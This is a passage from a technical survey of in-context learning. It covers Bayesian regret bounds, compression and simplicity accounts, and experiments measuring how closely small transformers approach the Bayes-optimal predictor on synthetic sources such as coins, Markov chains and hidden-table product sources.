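different transformers. With R = 100, a million documents come from about 921 transformers at most, even if N is astronomically large. Jeon and Van Roy suggest that an internet corpus might be similar, with most documents in a few large classes such as articles or academic writing and a scattering of oddities.

Their bound on the average regret over the corpus then has a simple form:

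average regret ≤ k · (cost of learning one transformer)/(MT) + ln(N)/T.

The predictor has to learn each transformer only once, however many documents that transformer generates, but this still takes a lot of text. For tiny transformers like the one above, with R = 100 and documents of 1,000 tokens, the error from learning them is 21 nats per token with a million documents, which is worse than guessing. With a billion documents, it is 0.04. So the "sufficiently large M" needed for only the in-context error to remain can be very large.

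Once the predictor knows all the transformers, a prompt only has to reveal which of them is writing. There are N possibilities, so this takes at most ln(N) nats, and

in-context regret per token ≤ ln(N)/τ.

The first preprint's setup was flawed because it defined ψ as the probabilities of the N transformers, without their weights. A predictor that knew only those probabilities would still have to learn a transformer's weights from the prompt, which could require far more information than ln(N). Jeon and Van Roy's later statement of the result includes the weights in ψ, and the bound then follows.

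If N is one million, not knowing the source adds at most ln(N) = 13.8 nats, on average, to the predictor's total loss over the prompt. For a 50-token prompt, that is 0.28 nats per token. Doubling the number of possible sources raises this limit by only 0.69 nats.

The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources, but it can still be too loose to be useful when the family of sources is very large. Suppose documents differ in 1,000 independent yes/no properties, such as whether the author is writing formally or whether the text is a translation. Then there are N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sources, and ln(N) is 693 nats. Over 50 tokens, the bound is 13.9 nats per token. This is useless, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a predictor that gives every token the same probability has a log loss of only 10.8 nats. The bound falls to that level at 64 tokens and to 0.28 nats per token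 at about 2,500.

In such a case the bound is useless, but the predictor may still be good. The exact error term is I(prompt; θ | ψ), and ln(N) is only an upper bound on it. One reason the term can be lower is that short prompts don't reveal all of a source's properties, and properties that haven't yet affected the text add no error. Another is that the sources are rarely equally likely. Under the Dirichlet prior above, the average entropy of the choice of transformer is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/R nats, whatever N is. For R = 100 this is 5.2 nats, or 0.10 per token over 50 tokens, even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ transformers, because almost none of them are ever used to generate text.

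For real text, nobody knows N or R, or whether a list of separate sources is a sensible description. The formula ln(N)/τ is therefore better for showing how regret would scale than for predicting its size for a particular language model. As one piece of outside evidence for their account, Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which randomly scrambling the labels in a prompt hardly hurt performance. They take this as a sign that the examples mainly help to select a known source.

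### What the theorems assume about the predictor and the prompt

The Bayes predictor in these proofs computes exact probabilities from the entire training corpus every time it makes a prediction. It has no weights, no training procedure and no limit on computation, and it learns from the corpus and from the prompt by the same operation. A real language model has to compress the corpus into its weights during training and then learn from the prompt by other means. The theorems leave out this difference, which is much of why in-context learning is surprising.

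These proofs also assume that the prompt comes from the same process as the training documents. This assumption rules out the unusual transitions between examples that Xie and colleagues had to handle. If a real prompt is not like any document in the corpus, the theorem does not apply to it.

The bound is on the mean regret over all τ tokens, including the words of the questions, while people who write prompts mostly care about the answer at the end. Suppose the source is a single random bit that affects only the last of 50 tokens. The predictor has no regret on the first 49 tokens and one bit on the last, so the mean is only 0.02 bits per token. When the source fixes a single distribution and every token is an independent draw from it, as with coin tosses, expected regret never rises from one token to the next, so it can't be higher on the last token than on average. In text, expected regret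 can rise. The bound also averages over sources, so regret may be much higher on a rare task than on a common one.

The theorems also don't show which algorithm a predictor uses. A predictor that listed all N sources and updated their weights would have the same regret as one that reached the same probabilities with a shorter computation.

In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) include Jeon and colleagues' work among theoretical studies whose bounds fall short of describing real models. They argue that regret bounds for large language models become nearly vacuous when the prompt has only a few examples, which is where in-context learning is most impressive. Whether that is true depends on the size of the family of sources, since 50 tokens are enough for a useful bound with a million sources but not with 2¹⁰⁰⁰. They also point out, correctly, that other sound learning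 methods have similar long-run rates, so the rates can't show that in-context learning is better.

### Predictors that fall short of the ideal

An appendix to the preprint extends the results to other predictors. Jeon and colleagues start from the gap to Bayes, which they call the misspecification error and write as the average of D(Bayes forecast ‖ Q's forecast) for any predictor Q. The formula does not give the size of the gap for a particular network, which requires measuring it or proving something about the network.

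The appendix does limit the gap for one class of imperfect predictors, those that carry out Bayesian inference perfectly but start from the wrong prior over ψ. Their average extra loss is at most

D(true prior ‖ wrong prior)/(MT).

The total error that a wrong prior adds therefore has a fixed limit, so its average effect per prediction shrinks as data accumulates. For a single sequence, the corresponding bound has the prior over θ in place of ψ, and T in place of MT. Suppose a predictor assigns probability 0.9 to the coin having bias 0.8 and 0.1 to it having bias 0.2, when in fact the two are equally likely. The divergence between the true prior and the predictor's is 0.74 bits. On average, the wrong prior adds at most that much to the total error over the whole sequence, even if there are a million tosses.

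But if the wrong prior gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence may be infinite, which makes the bound useless. The two-point predictor in the first section had this problem with a coin of bias 0.6.

Jeon and Van Roy's monograph includes a bound that still holds in this situation, though only one of its two parts shrinks with more data. Their example is a linear regression in which the learner ignores one of the d inputs. The bound levels off at 1/(2dσ²) nats per observation, where σ² is the noise variance. With 10 inputs and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.05 nats per observation.

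These results don't cover a predictor that has a reasonable prior but does the inference badly. A trained transformer may well be such a predictor, and it might not be exactly Bayesian under any prior. Bounding its errors requires analyzing the network itself, as Wakayama and Suzuki do for a simplified transformer with uniform attention.

Joo and Klabjan measured how the shortfall shows up in practice. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on prompts of 50 examples, each pairing an input with the noisy value of an unknown function. The functions were random combinations of sine and cosine waves, and the number of frequencies varied from prompt to prompt, so the exact Bayes predictor was available for comparison. Joo and Klabjan then counted how many examples each predictor needed to reach a given accuracy. For modest accuracy, the transformers were about as efficient as the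 Bayes predictor. For high accuracy, they often needed about 1.5 times as many examples. (The test prompts had up to 100 examples, twice the length used in training, which may account for some of the difference.)

A small constant gap is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that after t examples the Bayes predictor has regret c/t, and the network has the same regret plus a fixed gap g. To reach regret r, the Bayes predictor needs c/r examples and the network needs c/(r − g), which is r/(r − g) times as many. This ratio is only 1.11 when r is 10 times the gap, but it is 1.5 when r is 3 times the gap, and if r is no larger than the gap, the network never reaches it. Joo and Klabjan prove a related result, that in-context learning can stay efficient only under strict conditions such as a negligible excess error. They conclude that more data and larger models are unlikely to fix the problem.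 In the simple calculation, though, anything that reduces g would at least delay the inefficiency until r is smaller.

Jeon and Van Roy suspect that large language models are also far from ideal in pretraining. They compare their theory with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to real models in 2022. In the fitted law, the part of the loss due to limited data falls as T^(−0.28), where T is now the number of training tokens. In the theory, it can fall roughly as 1/T. Ten times as much data would then remove about 90% of this part of the loss, compared with 48% under the fitted law. Jeon and Van Roy infer that current training methods leave much of the information in the data unused.

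Their own formula allows another explanation. The ideal predictor's regret is I(data; θ)/T, which falls as 1/T only if more data would add little information about the source. If the information kept growing as T^0.72 over the range Hoffmann and colleagues measured, even an ideal learner's regret would fall only as T^(−0.28). The slow improvement could be due to inefficient training or to the richness of human text, and we can't tell which from the scaling law alone.

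## Proofs that treat in-context learning as data compression

The last section measured a predictor's errors in bits. Any predictor can also be used to compress data. A method called arithmetic coding stores each token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave that token, and a receiver who runs the same predictor can recover the tokens. The size of the compressed file is therefore the predictor's total log loss, plus a small overhead for the whole sequence. This links in-context learning to a formal version of Occam's razor, the maxim that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one.

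### Coding a sequence while learning from it

A two-part code compresses data by writing down a model and then the data, coded with that model's probabilities. A prequential code leaves out the model. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained predictor. The sender codes each token with the current predictor, and both then update it on that token, so each token is coded by a predictor fitted to the earlier ones.

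Suppose a coin gives seven heads and then a tail. A predictor that treats the coin as fair uses 1 bit per toss, or 8 bits in total. The uniform-prior predictor from the first section gives the seven heads probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, and gives the tail 1/9. These multiply to 1/72, so the sequence takes log₂ 72 = 6.17 bits. The total is the same wherever the tail falls. Someone who knew beforehand that a bias of 7/8 would fit best would need 4.35 bits, so having to learn the bias adds 1.82 bits.

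Learning doesn't always improve compression. For a sequence of four heads and four tails, the uniform-prior predictor needs log₂ 630 ≈ 9.30 bits, while the fair-coin predictor still needs only 8.

### Next-token loss as a code length

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) applies prequential coding to transformers. The paper treats the network's fixed weights as a learner, T, which takes the data so far and returns a fitted predictor, p. That predictor exists only in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads the prompt. The sum of the next-token losses over a dataset D is then exactly the prequential code length, L(D; T). Training on next-token loss therefore searches for a learner that compresses well across many datasets.

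To connect this with simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest one that does so when given y. A description of the learner followed by the prequential code is one way to reproduce the data, so

K(D) ≤ L(D; T) + K(T).

The same file also yields the fitted predictor, since the receiver can run T on D. With a standard identity for Kolmogorov complexity, and ignoring small terms, this gives

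K(p) + K(D | p) ≤ L(D; T) + K(T).

The left side is the complexity of the fitted predictor plus the information about the data that the predictor leaves out. If the right side is small, the predictor must be simple and capture most of the pattern in the data.

But training reduces only L(D; T), and the inequality also contains K(T). Elmoznino and colleagues note that K(T) is close to zero for a short learning program such as gradient descent. For a trained transformer, they rely on the variety of training datasets to stop the learner from memorising any one of them. By a rough count, their four-layer transformers have two million weights, or 64 million bits at 32 bits each. One of their datasets has 1,000 data points, and in the hardest task each answer carries at most 6.3 bits, so 1,000 answers carry at most 6,300 bits. If the shortest available description of the learner were 64 million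 bits long, the inequality would put almost no limit on the complexity of the model the learner fits to one dataset.

A much shorter description exists because the tasks were synthetic, so a few pages of code and a random seed are enough to regenerate the training data and retrain the network. This makes K(T) small, but it also makes K(D) small, because the same code can run the pseudorandom generator that produced the noise in the data. Kolmogorov complexity then no longer separates pattern from noise.

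### Trying it on small transformers

Elmoznino and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture. One learned to predict the labels of new inputs, as in ordinary in-context learning, and the other learned to predict the labels of inputs already in its context, which rewards only low training error. Both networks had to compress the context into 128 numbers before receiving the query, so that the second could not look up the answer.

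The experiments used 10,000 training tasks of each kind and 100 new ones for testing. The tasks were noisy linear functions of three inputs, sums of three sine waves, and the game Mastermind, in which each example is a guess at a hidden eight-digit code with two counts of how many digits are right. With short contexts, the network trained on new inputs had lower error than the other network on all three, by a small margin for linear functions and a larger one for the harder tasks. With long contexts the two networks did equally well, as the theory predicts, because a predictor's complexity matters less when there is more data.

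In another experiment, the networks had to output the coefficients of a polynomial. Given 15 noisy points, the network trained on old inputs used high-degree terms to fit the noise, while the other network produced smoother curves close to the true function. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that ordinary in-context learning fits simple predictors. But the training functions never had a degree above three, so a network could learn that higher-degree terms are useless. A Bayes predictor with that prior would also drop those terms.

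Elmoznino and colleagues also trained a small conventional network from scratch on each dataset by gradient descent. It did worse than in-context learning when there were few examples, but on Mastermind it did better when there were many. They suggest that a transformer underfits because it must learn in one pass through its layers, whereas gradient descent can run for as long as necessary. Among the in-context learners, only a transformer without the 128-number bottleneck did well on Mastermind, but state-space models, a different kind of sequence network, beat it on text from hidden Markov models.

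They also gave Mastermind to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It had a higher loss than the small transformer trained on the game, and even than a baseline that assigned each label a probability equal to its frequency in the prompt. Much stronger models now exist, so we can't infer from this result what language models can do. But it shows that a model can compress its training text well and still compress an unfamiliar task poorly.

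### When a simple and a complex hypothesis both fit

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested the preference for simplicity by making one family of tasks a special case of another. In an order-1 Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, while in an order-3 chain it depends on the last three. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols have no effect, so a sequence from an order-1 chain is always consistent with the more complex order-3 family.

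Transformers were trained on an equal mixture of order-1 and order-3 sequences. On new order-1 sequences, their predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the current symbol, and on order-3 sequences they matched how often each had followed the last three symbols. An experiment with linear regression, in which half the tasks used all d inputs and half used only the first d/2, gave a similar result. When the prompt contained between d/2 and d examples, both families could fit it perfectly, and the networks' predictions were closer to those of the simpler family, which used d/2 inputs.

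Bayes' rule explains this without any added preference for simplicity. If the same coin is equally likely to be fair or to have an unknown bias with a uniform prior, then four heads and four tails favor the fair coin by 630 to 256, or about 2.5 to 1. The flexible hypothesis includes fair coins, but it also spreads its probability over many biases that fit the data poorly. Seven heads and one tail favor the flexible hypothesis by 256 to 72, or about 3.6 to 1.

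For long sequences of length T, Deora and colleagues use a standard approximation:

log P(sequence | order s) ≈ best fit of order s − ½ Vˢ(V − 1) log T,

where V is the number of symbols. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54, and each of them costs about ½ log₂ T bits. If the sequence really depends on the last three symbols, the gain in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually outweighs the penalty, which grows only logarithmically.

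Their most informative experiment was a control that trained transformers on order-3 chains alone. These networks did not match the simpler statistics on order-1 sequences. The same happened in regression when every training task used all the inputs. These networks had also minimised next-token loss, and so prequential code length, but they showed no preference for the simpler family. The preference must therefore have come from the mixture of training tasks. Networks learned the order-1 statistics even when only 10% of the training sequences were order-1.

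Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, with 50 prompts per condition. Each example was a string of five to seven bits with a label. One rule for the label was to copy the first bit, and the other was to take the majority of three later bits. When both rules fitted all the examples, GPT-4 followed the copying rule on a query where the rules disagreed. When the examples contradicted the copying rule, its answers matched the majority rule more often. Copying the first bit is the shorter rule, but it is probably also more common in training text, and the experiment can't show which of these explains GPT-4's preference.

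### An architecture as a prior over predictors

Some predictors can also be more probable than others before a network has seen any data. *The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) gives a bound on regret that depends on these initial probabilities. The paper starts with a roughly uniform prior over all settings of a network's weights. Some predictors result from many more settings than others, so the prior over predictors is very uneven.

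Let w be the share of all weight settings whose predictions are within ε² bits per token of the truth, as measured by KL divergence. The Bayes predictor for this prior then satisfies

regret per token ≤ ε² + (1/n) log₂ 1/w

after n tokens. If one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ is within 0.01 bits of the truth, the regret over 10,000 tokens is at most 0.02 bits per token, however many weights the network has. The quantity log₂ 1/w is the number of bits needed to point out that neighbourhood of the truth, so Feder and colleagues call a predictor simple when w is large.

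A small example shows how architecture changes this measure. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight, chosen uniformly between −1 and 1. The weight is within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.10. If the model instead multiplies by two such weights, it can express the same functions, but the product is within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.33. Specifying a multiplier in this range now takes 1.6 bits, down from 3.3, while specifying one beyond 0.9 in either direction takes 7.6 bits, up from 3.3. Feder and colleagues observe a similar effect in stacks of many linear layers, which favour matrices with few large eigenvalues.

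The bound assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true source. It applies to a predictor that averages over all settings, while ordinary training produces a single setting. Feder and colleagues point out that gradient descent with suitable added noise samples settings in proportion to their posterior probability, so averaging several networks trained this way would approximate the averaged predictor. The bound also concerns learning weights from training data, so applying it to a prompt would require knowing which in-context predictors the trained network makes easy to reach.

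### Counting the cost of computation

Jeon and Van Roy deliberately leave computation out of their framework, and Kolmogorov complexity leaves it out too, since the shortest program may take longer than the age of the universe to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put in a time limit. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, they choose the one that minimises

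length of program + expected log loss on the data.

The first term, epiplexity, is the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. The second, time-bounded entropy, is what still looks random to that observer.

The limit matters when data come from a secure pseudorandom generator, which might expand a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is 128 bits, and a short program can reproduce it from the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that to any efficient observer without the seed, the output has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no structure. The limit therefore fixes the problem with the synthetic datasets above, where noise from a generator counted as pattern.

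In one experiment on in-context learning, they gave a transformer a table of transition probabilities for a Markov chain with eight symbols, left out some of the rows, and had it predict a sequence of 512 symbols from that chain. The network could look up the probabilities in the rows it had, but it had to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. It learned to look up probabilities first and to estimate them later, and its final loss matched what the two skills together allow. Estimated epiplexity was highest when only some of the rows were missing, so that the network needed both skills.

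The program that generated these sequences has the whole table, so it only looks up rows and never estimates anything. The network therefore learned a skill that the program does not use. With unlimited computing power, the difference would hardly matter, because a short program could try every possible table and keep those that fit. A network with limited computing power needs a faster method, which takes extra bits to describe.

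Sometimes there may be no quick method. In a harder version, the network had to work out hidden bits from the output of a scrambling rule, and the computation needed to train it grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Finzi and colleagues also prove that if a certain class of functions exists that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, no efficient predictor that models such a function well in the easy direction can satisfy Bayes' theorem. No practical network could then match the Bayes predictor for sources like these.

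The prequential code for a network's training data is a poor measure of the trained network's complexity, because the code's expected length is the entropy of the data plus the total regret (the same split as in Jeon and colleagues' formula). A network trained on random bits would produce an enormous code even though it learned nothing. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a code that leaves out the entropy. A student network proposes its own training samples, a teacher network picks among them, and the file records only the picks. This uses bits only where teacher and student disagree.

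For networks with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the code used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. At equal loss, larger networks compressed to fewer bits than smaller ones. Counting weights can therefore greatly overstate a network's complexity, and the 64 million bits above may be far too high. However, the code describes the student, not the teacher that learned from real data.

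### Simple in which language?

Every measure of complexity depends on a language for describing predictors. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. No language can make every predictor simple, so any choice of language favours some predictors over others.

Elmoznino and colleagues consider the worry about the choice of programming language overblown, because a rule's complexity in any two general-purpose languages differs by at most a constant. That constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, which could easily be thousands of bits. Twenty yes/no labels in a prompt carry at most 20 bits. With so little data, changing the language can reverse which of two rules is simpler.

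Results from Feder and colleagues and from Deora and colleagues suggest that a trained network's effective language depends on its architecture and training data. A code that describes a predictor in L bits is equivalent to a prior that gives it probability 2⁻ᴸ, so the compression account then needs the same unknown prior as the Bayesian one. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that the compression account is still the better explanation, because a Bayesian can explain any success on an unfamiliar task by saying afterward that the prior must have been right. But for such cases they suggest that the learner may have a helpful inductive bias, which is just as easy to say afterward.

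Next-token loss equals code length for every network, trained or not, so no experiment can refute that identity. The compression account makes a falsifiable prediction only if someone fixes the description lengths beforehand. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) derives such a prediction for training networks, which is that the best choice should shift from simple rules to complex ones that predict better as data accumulate. Suppose one rule takes 10 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.5 bits per example, and another takes 40 bits and has a loss of 0.2. The first gives the shorter total code length up to 100 examples, and the second does after that. The same calculation would apply to examples in a prompt. With Markov chains, the known mixture of training tasks determines the description lengths, so researchers can calculate the switching point before the test. Nobody has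 comparable description lengths for a language model trained on internet text.

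## Experiments comparing small transformers with the Bayes predictor

The proofs so far concern an ideal predictor, and experiments are needed to measure how close a trained network comes to it. Nobody can do this exactly on internet text, because the prior is unknown. With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the prior and can calculate the ideal prediction.

### How to measure the gap

The experimenter picks a family of sources and a prior, draws a new source for every training sequence, and trains a transformer on next-token prediction in the usual way. After training, new sequences go both to the transformer and to a program that computes the Bayes forecast B. If the next token turns out to be x, the network's gap on that token is

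gap = log₂ [B(x)/Q(x)],

where Q is the network's forecast. The average over many test sequences is the gap to Bayes.

In the example of the coin with two possible biases, suppose a network gives a probability of 0.6 that the next flip is a 1, while the Bayes predictor gives 0.68. The network's loss is 0.18 bits higher than the Bayes predictor's if a 1 comes next, and 0.32 bits lower if a 0 comes next. On average, it is 0.02 bits higher.

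Subtracting the Bayes predictor's loss from the transformer's removes the loss caused by the source's own randomness, which no predictor can avoid. Because both predictors are tested on the same sequences, the difference is also much less noisy than either loss. The true average gap can't be negative if the test sources come from the training prior, but it can be if the experimenter picks one particular source, since the Bayes predictor is best only on average over the prior.

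### Earlier comparisons

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained transformers on artificial datasets from a chosen prior, hiding some of the labels and having the network predict them. By the same argument as in the first section, this training favours the exact Bayes forecast. They checked how close a network comes to it on Gaussian processes, a kind of prior over curves for which an exact formula exists. The network's averages and confidence bands were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. For a harder prior with no exact formula, the network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster. (This has become a practical technique: Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, use a transformer trained on simulated data to estimate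 quantities such as treatment effects in about 0.02 seconds per dataset.)

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, studied mixtures of task families. In one experiment the tasks were linear functions of ten inputs, with a first weight of 3 in half of them and −3 in the other half. They trained with squared error rather than log loss, so the ideal prediction was the posterior average of the answer, and the gaps between the transformer and the ideal predictor are not in bits. A 12-layer transformer's errors almost exactly matched the ideal predictor's at every prompt length. They also collected the transformer's answers to 20 inputs and solved for the weights of the linear function it was applying, and these matched the ideal predictor's too. This is stronger evidence than matching errors, because two predictors can have equally large errors but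 make different predictions.

Panwar and colleagues also found that their transformers preferred low-frequency waves only when low frequencies were more common in training. When high frequencies were more common, the preference reversed. This agrees with the control experiment by Deora and colleagues, in which a preference for simple Markov chains disappeared when the training mixture did not include them. Transformers departed from the Bayes predictor on families missing from training, and these departures depend on how varied the training tasks are.

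*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) had a more ambitious aim, which was to approximate the predictor that averages over all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can calculate that average, so the paper made its exact comparison on a simpler family, Markov chains whose memory varies in length. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched the optimal predictor. On sequences four times as long, only the LSTMs still predicted well.

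### Chains with a variable memory

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) studies the same kind of source in more detail. One of its examples has three symbols, a, b and c. If the last symbol was b or c, it alone determines the probabilities of the next one, but if it was a, the symbol before it matters too. A predictor therefore has to learn both the probabilities and how far back to look in each case.

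With three symbols and a memory of up to five, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ possible memory structures. The Bayes predictor averages over all of them, and a compression algorithm from the 1990s called context-tree weighting does this exactly without listing them. Zhou and colleagues proved that its forecast can be written as a short sum. For a maximum memory of D symbols, it is

forecast for a = Σ wₗ · (countₗ(a) + ½)/(totalₗ + 3/2), with l running from 0 to D.

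Here countₗ(a) is the number of times a has followed the last l symbols earlier in the sequence, and totalₗ is the number of times any symbol has. The weight wₗ is the posterior probability that l is the right number of symbols to look back at this point. If "c, a" has occurred four times and b followed it three times, the l = 2 forecast for b is 3.5/5.5, or 0.64.

The transformers were trained on sequences from 20,000 random structures and tested on 8,192 new ones, with contexts of 1,536 symbols. A one-layer transformer did little better than a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each symbol. Transformers with two or more layers stayed fairly close to the Bayes predictor across the whole context. Extra layers helped a little, up to about four. Kneser–Ney smoothing, an older language-modelling method, did much worse even with tuned settings, because it mostly relies on a single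 memory length.

Zhou and colleagues also designed a transformer that carries out context-tree weighting. It needs D + 2 layers, seven in this case, so the trained two-layer networks must have been doing something else. To see what might be enough, they built the early stages of a two-layer network by hand to supply statistics about earlier matches, and trained only the rest. The hybrid performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer when given counts, and worse when given only frequencies. That makes sense, because a symbol following in 3 cases out of 4 is weaker evidence than its following in 300 out of 400. Still, similar performance doesn't prove that the trained networks work the same way.

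### Sources in which contexts share information

Feder and Urbanke wanted sources in which what follows one symbol helps predict what follows another, so that a network could do well only by discovering what the contexts share. A Markov chain whose contexts have nothing in common lacks this property. Apart from the coins, all their sources are chains in which the current token determines the distribution of the next. They also computed the Bayes forecasts numerically and reported the networks' gaps from them in bits.

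In the product source, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of whole numbers from 1 to 8, and the two numbers follow separate chains. The table that assigns tokens to pairs is the same in all training sequences. An ordinary chain on 64 tokens has 64 × 63 = 4,032 free probabilities, while two separate chains on 8 values have 2 × 8 × 7 = 112, so a predictor that uses the pairs has far fewer probabilities to estimate from each sequence.

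The hidden version draws a new table for every sequence, so a predictor has to work out from the sequence which tokens belong together. Each token stands for a pair of values, the first with 2 options and the second with 8. The vocabulary is limited to 16 tokens so that the exact forecast can be computed.

Two more sources have 64 tokens and no pairs. In the shared-base source, some tokens are common across contexts, much as "the" is common after many different words. The generator then randomly distorts this shared pattern in a different way for each context. In the uniform-base source there is no common pattern, and the contexts share only the strength of the distortion. That strength is L, the number of random probability lists that the generator multiplies together, which ranges from 0 to 8. A higher L means that each token has fewer likely successors. At L = 0 there is no distortion,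 so every context has the same distribution and the order of the tokens carries no information.

Finally, a pooled source picks one of the three 64-token families at random for each sequence.

### Gaps by number of layers

On coins, a two-layer network was almost perfect. Its total gap over 256 predictions was 0.0017 bits with the two-point prior and −0.0002 with the uniform one, each with a standard error of about 0.0013. The other sources were harder:

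| Source | Layers | Largest gap (bits per token) | Gap after 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, known table | 2 | 0.124 | 0.004 to 0.009 |
| Product, known table | 4 | 0.044 and 0.049 | 0.001 to 0.006 |
| Product, hidden table | 2 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.105 and 0.096 |
| Product, hidden table | 8 | 0.025 and 0.022 | 0.0024 and 0.0018 |
| Uniform base | 2 | 0.087 | 0.024 to 0.068 |
| Uniform base | 4 | 0.037 and 0.041 | 0.00003 to 0.028 |
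| Shared base | 2 | 0.217 and 0.220 | – |
| Shared base | 8 | 0.007 and 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.004 |

Figures joined by "and" come from two training runs, and ranges cover several values of L. For the pooled source, the four-layer networks had gaps of 0.005 and 0.003 bits after four tokens.

Oddly, the two-layer network's largest gap from the Bayes predictor on the uniform-base source came at L = 0, where every token is noise. The Bayes predictor soon converges to equal probabilities for all 64 tokens. The network converged more slowly, presumably because it kept adjusting its predictions to coincidental patterns.

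The known-table results can also be compared with Joo and Klabjan's finding that transformers need about 1.5 times as many examples as the Bayes predictor to reach high accuracy. Feder and Urbanke counted the tokens each predictor needed to reduce its regret to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits. In six of twelve comparisons, the two-layer network needed the same number as the Bayes predictor. In the other six it needed about 1.2 times as many, the smallest difference the test could detect. If the gap between the two predictors were fixed, this ratio would have been larger for a stricter target.

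### The table that two layers failed to find

The networks fell short of the Bayes predictor most clearly on the hidden table. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes predictor had a regret of 0.038 bits per token, while the two-layer networks had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134. Feder and Urbanke also computed the forecasts of a second Bayesian predictor, which treats the 16 tokens as an ordinary chain and ignores the pairs. Its regret was 0.124, slightly lower than the networks'. Four times as much training reduced the networks' regrets only to 0.128 and 0.120.

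Eight-layer networks reached 0.040 in both runs. With four layers, identical settings and the longer training, one run finished at 0.107 and the other at 0.056. A single run at that size would therefore have been weak evidence about whether four layers are enough.

There are 259,459,200 essentially different tables, all equally likely, so by the bound in the section on information terms, uncertainty about the table can add at most log₂ 259,459,200 = 27.95 bits to the Bayes predictor's total loss over a whole sequence. The measured increase over 1,024 predictions was 27.50 bits, so the sequence contains nearly all the information needed to identify the table. The Bayes predictor incurs this loss only once per sequence. Beyond the Bayes predictor's loss, the two-layer networks lost 108 and 105 bits, and the eight-layer networks lost 9.6 and 8.5.

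A network can't list 259 million tables. Feder and Urbanke suggest that it compares what follows each token, since tokens that share a value have similar successors, and that it needs several layers to do so, some to collect the counts and others to compare them. Their explanation fits where the errors were largest. The eight-layer networks' gap peaked at 256 tokens, when many tables are still plausible and the ideal forecast requires weighing them against each other, whereas few tables are left by 1,024 tokens.

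The experiment doesn't show that the number of layers made the difference. The eight-layer networks were also four times as wide as the two-layer ones, with about 26 million weights against half a million, and used a different training schedule. More training alone did little for the small networks, but doubling the training of one eight-layer network cut the gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. So size matters, whether through depth, width or both.

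### What a prior is worth, by hand

Feder and Urbanke trained one network on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on the first kind of coin. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower, with a standard error of 0.015.

Suppose the coin's bias is 0.2 and we toss it 256 times. We can split the bits needed to describe the tosses into those for the number of 1s and those for their order. Given the number of 1s, every order is equally likely whatever the bias, so describing the order takes the same number of bits for every predictor involved.

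The uniform prior makes all 257 possible numbers of 1s equally likely, so encoding the number takes log₂ 257 = 8.01 bits. Someone who knows the bias expects about 51 ones, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 6.4. The entropy of a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation s is about log₂(4.13s), which gives 4.73 bits. The uniform prior's total regret is therefore 8.01 − 4.73 = 3.28 bits.

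The two-point prior gives the sequence half of its true probability, plus a negligible amount from the other bias, so its regret is 1 bit. The two priors' regrets therefore differ by 2.28 bits, which agrees with the network's 2.293 to within its standard error. The experimenters did not score the first toss, but both priors give it probability one half, so leaving it out does not change the difference. On the same test sequences, the two exact Bayes predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

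### Predicting what happens in new situations

Training aims for a small gap on ordinary test sequences, so Feder and Urbanke also considered four other situations. For each, they used only the family and the prior to work out how the Bayes predictor behaves, then checked whether the trained networks behaved the same way.

**Scrambled labels.** They took a network trained on the product source with the known table and gave it sequences in which a random permutation had relabelled all 64 tokens. The sequences were as predictable as before, but reading the tokens with the old table now gave pairs whose two values no longer followed separate chains. The Bayes predictor can't give up its belief in separate chains, because its prior contains nothing else. Its regret therefore never goes to zero but approaches

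H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

U and V are the current pair, read with the old table, and U′ and V′ are the next pair. The first two terms together are the lowest loss that two separate chains can achieve on this sequence, and the last term is the lowest loss for any predictor.

With L = 4 for both chains, the limit was 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer network's regret was 2.309 and the Bayes predictor's was 2.299. Most of the gap between the network and the limit arises because the limit is for an endless sequence. With L = 1, the limit was 0.966, the Bayes predictor's regret was 1.039 and the network's was 1.040.

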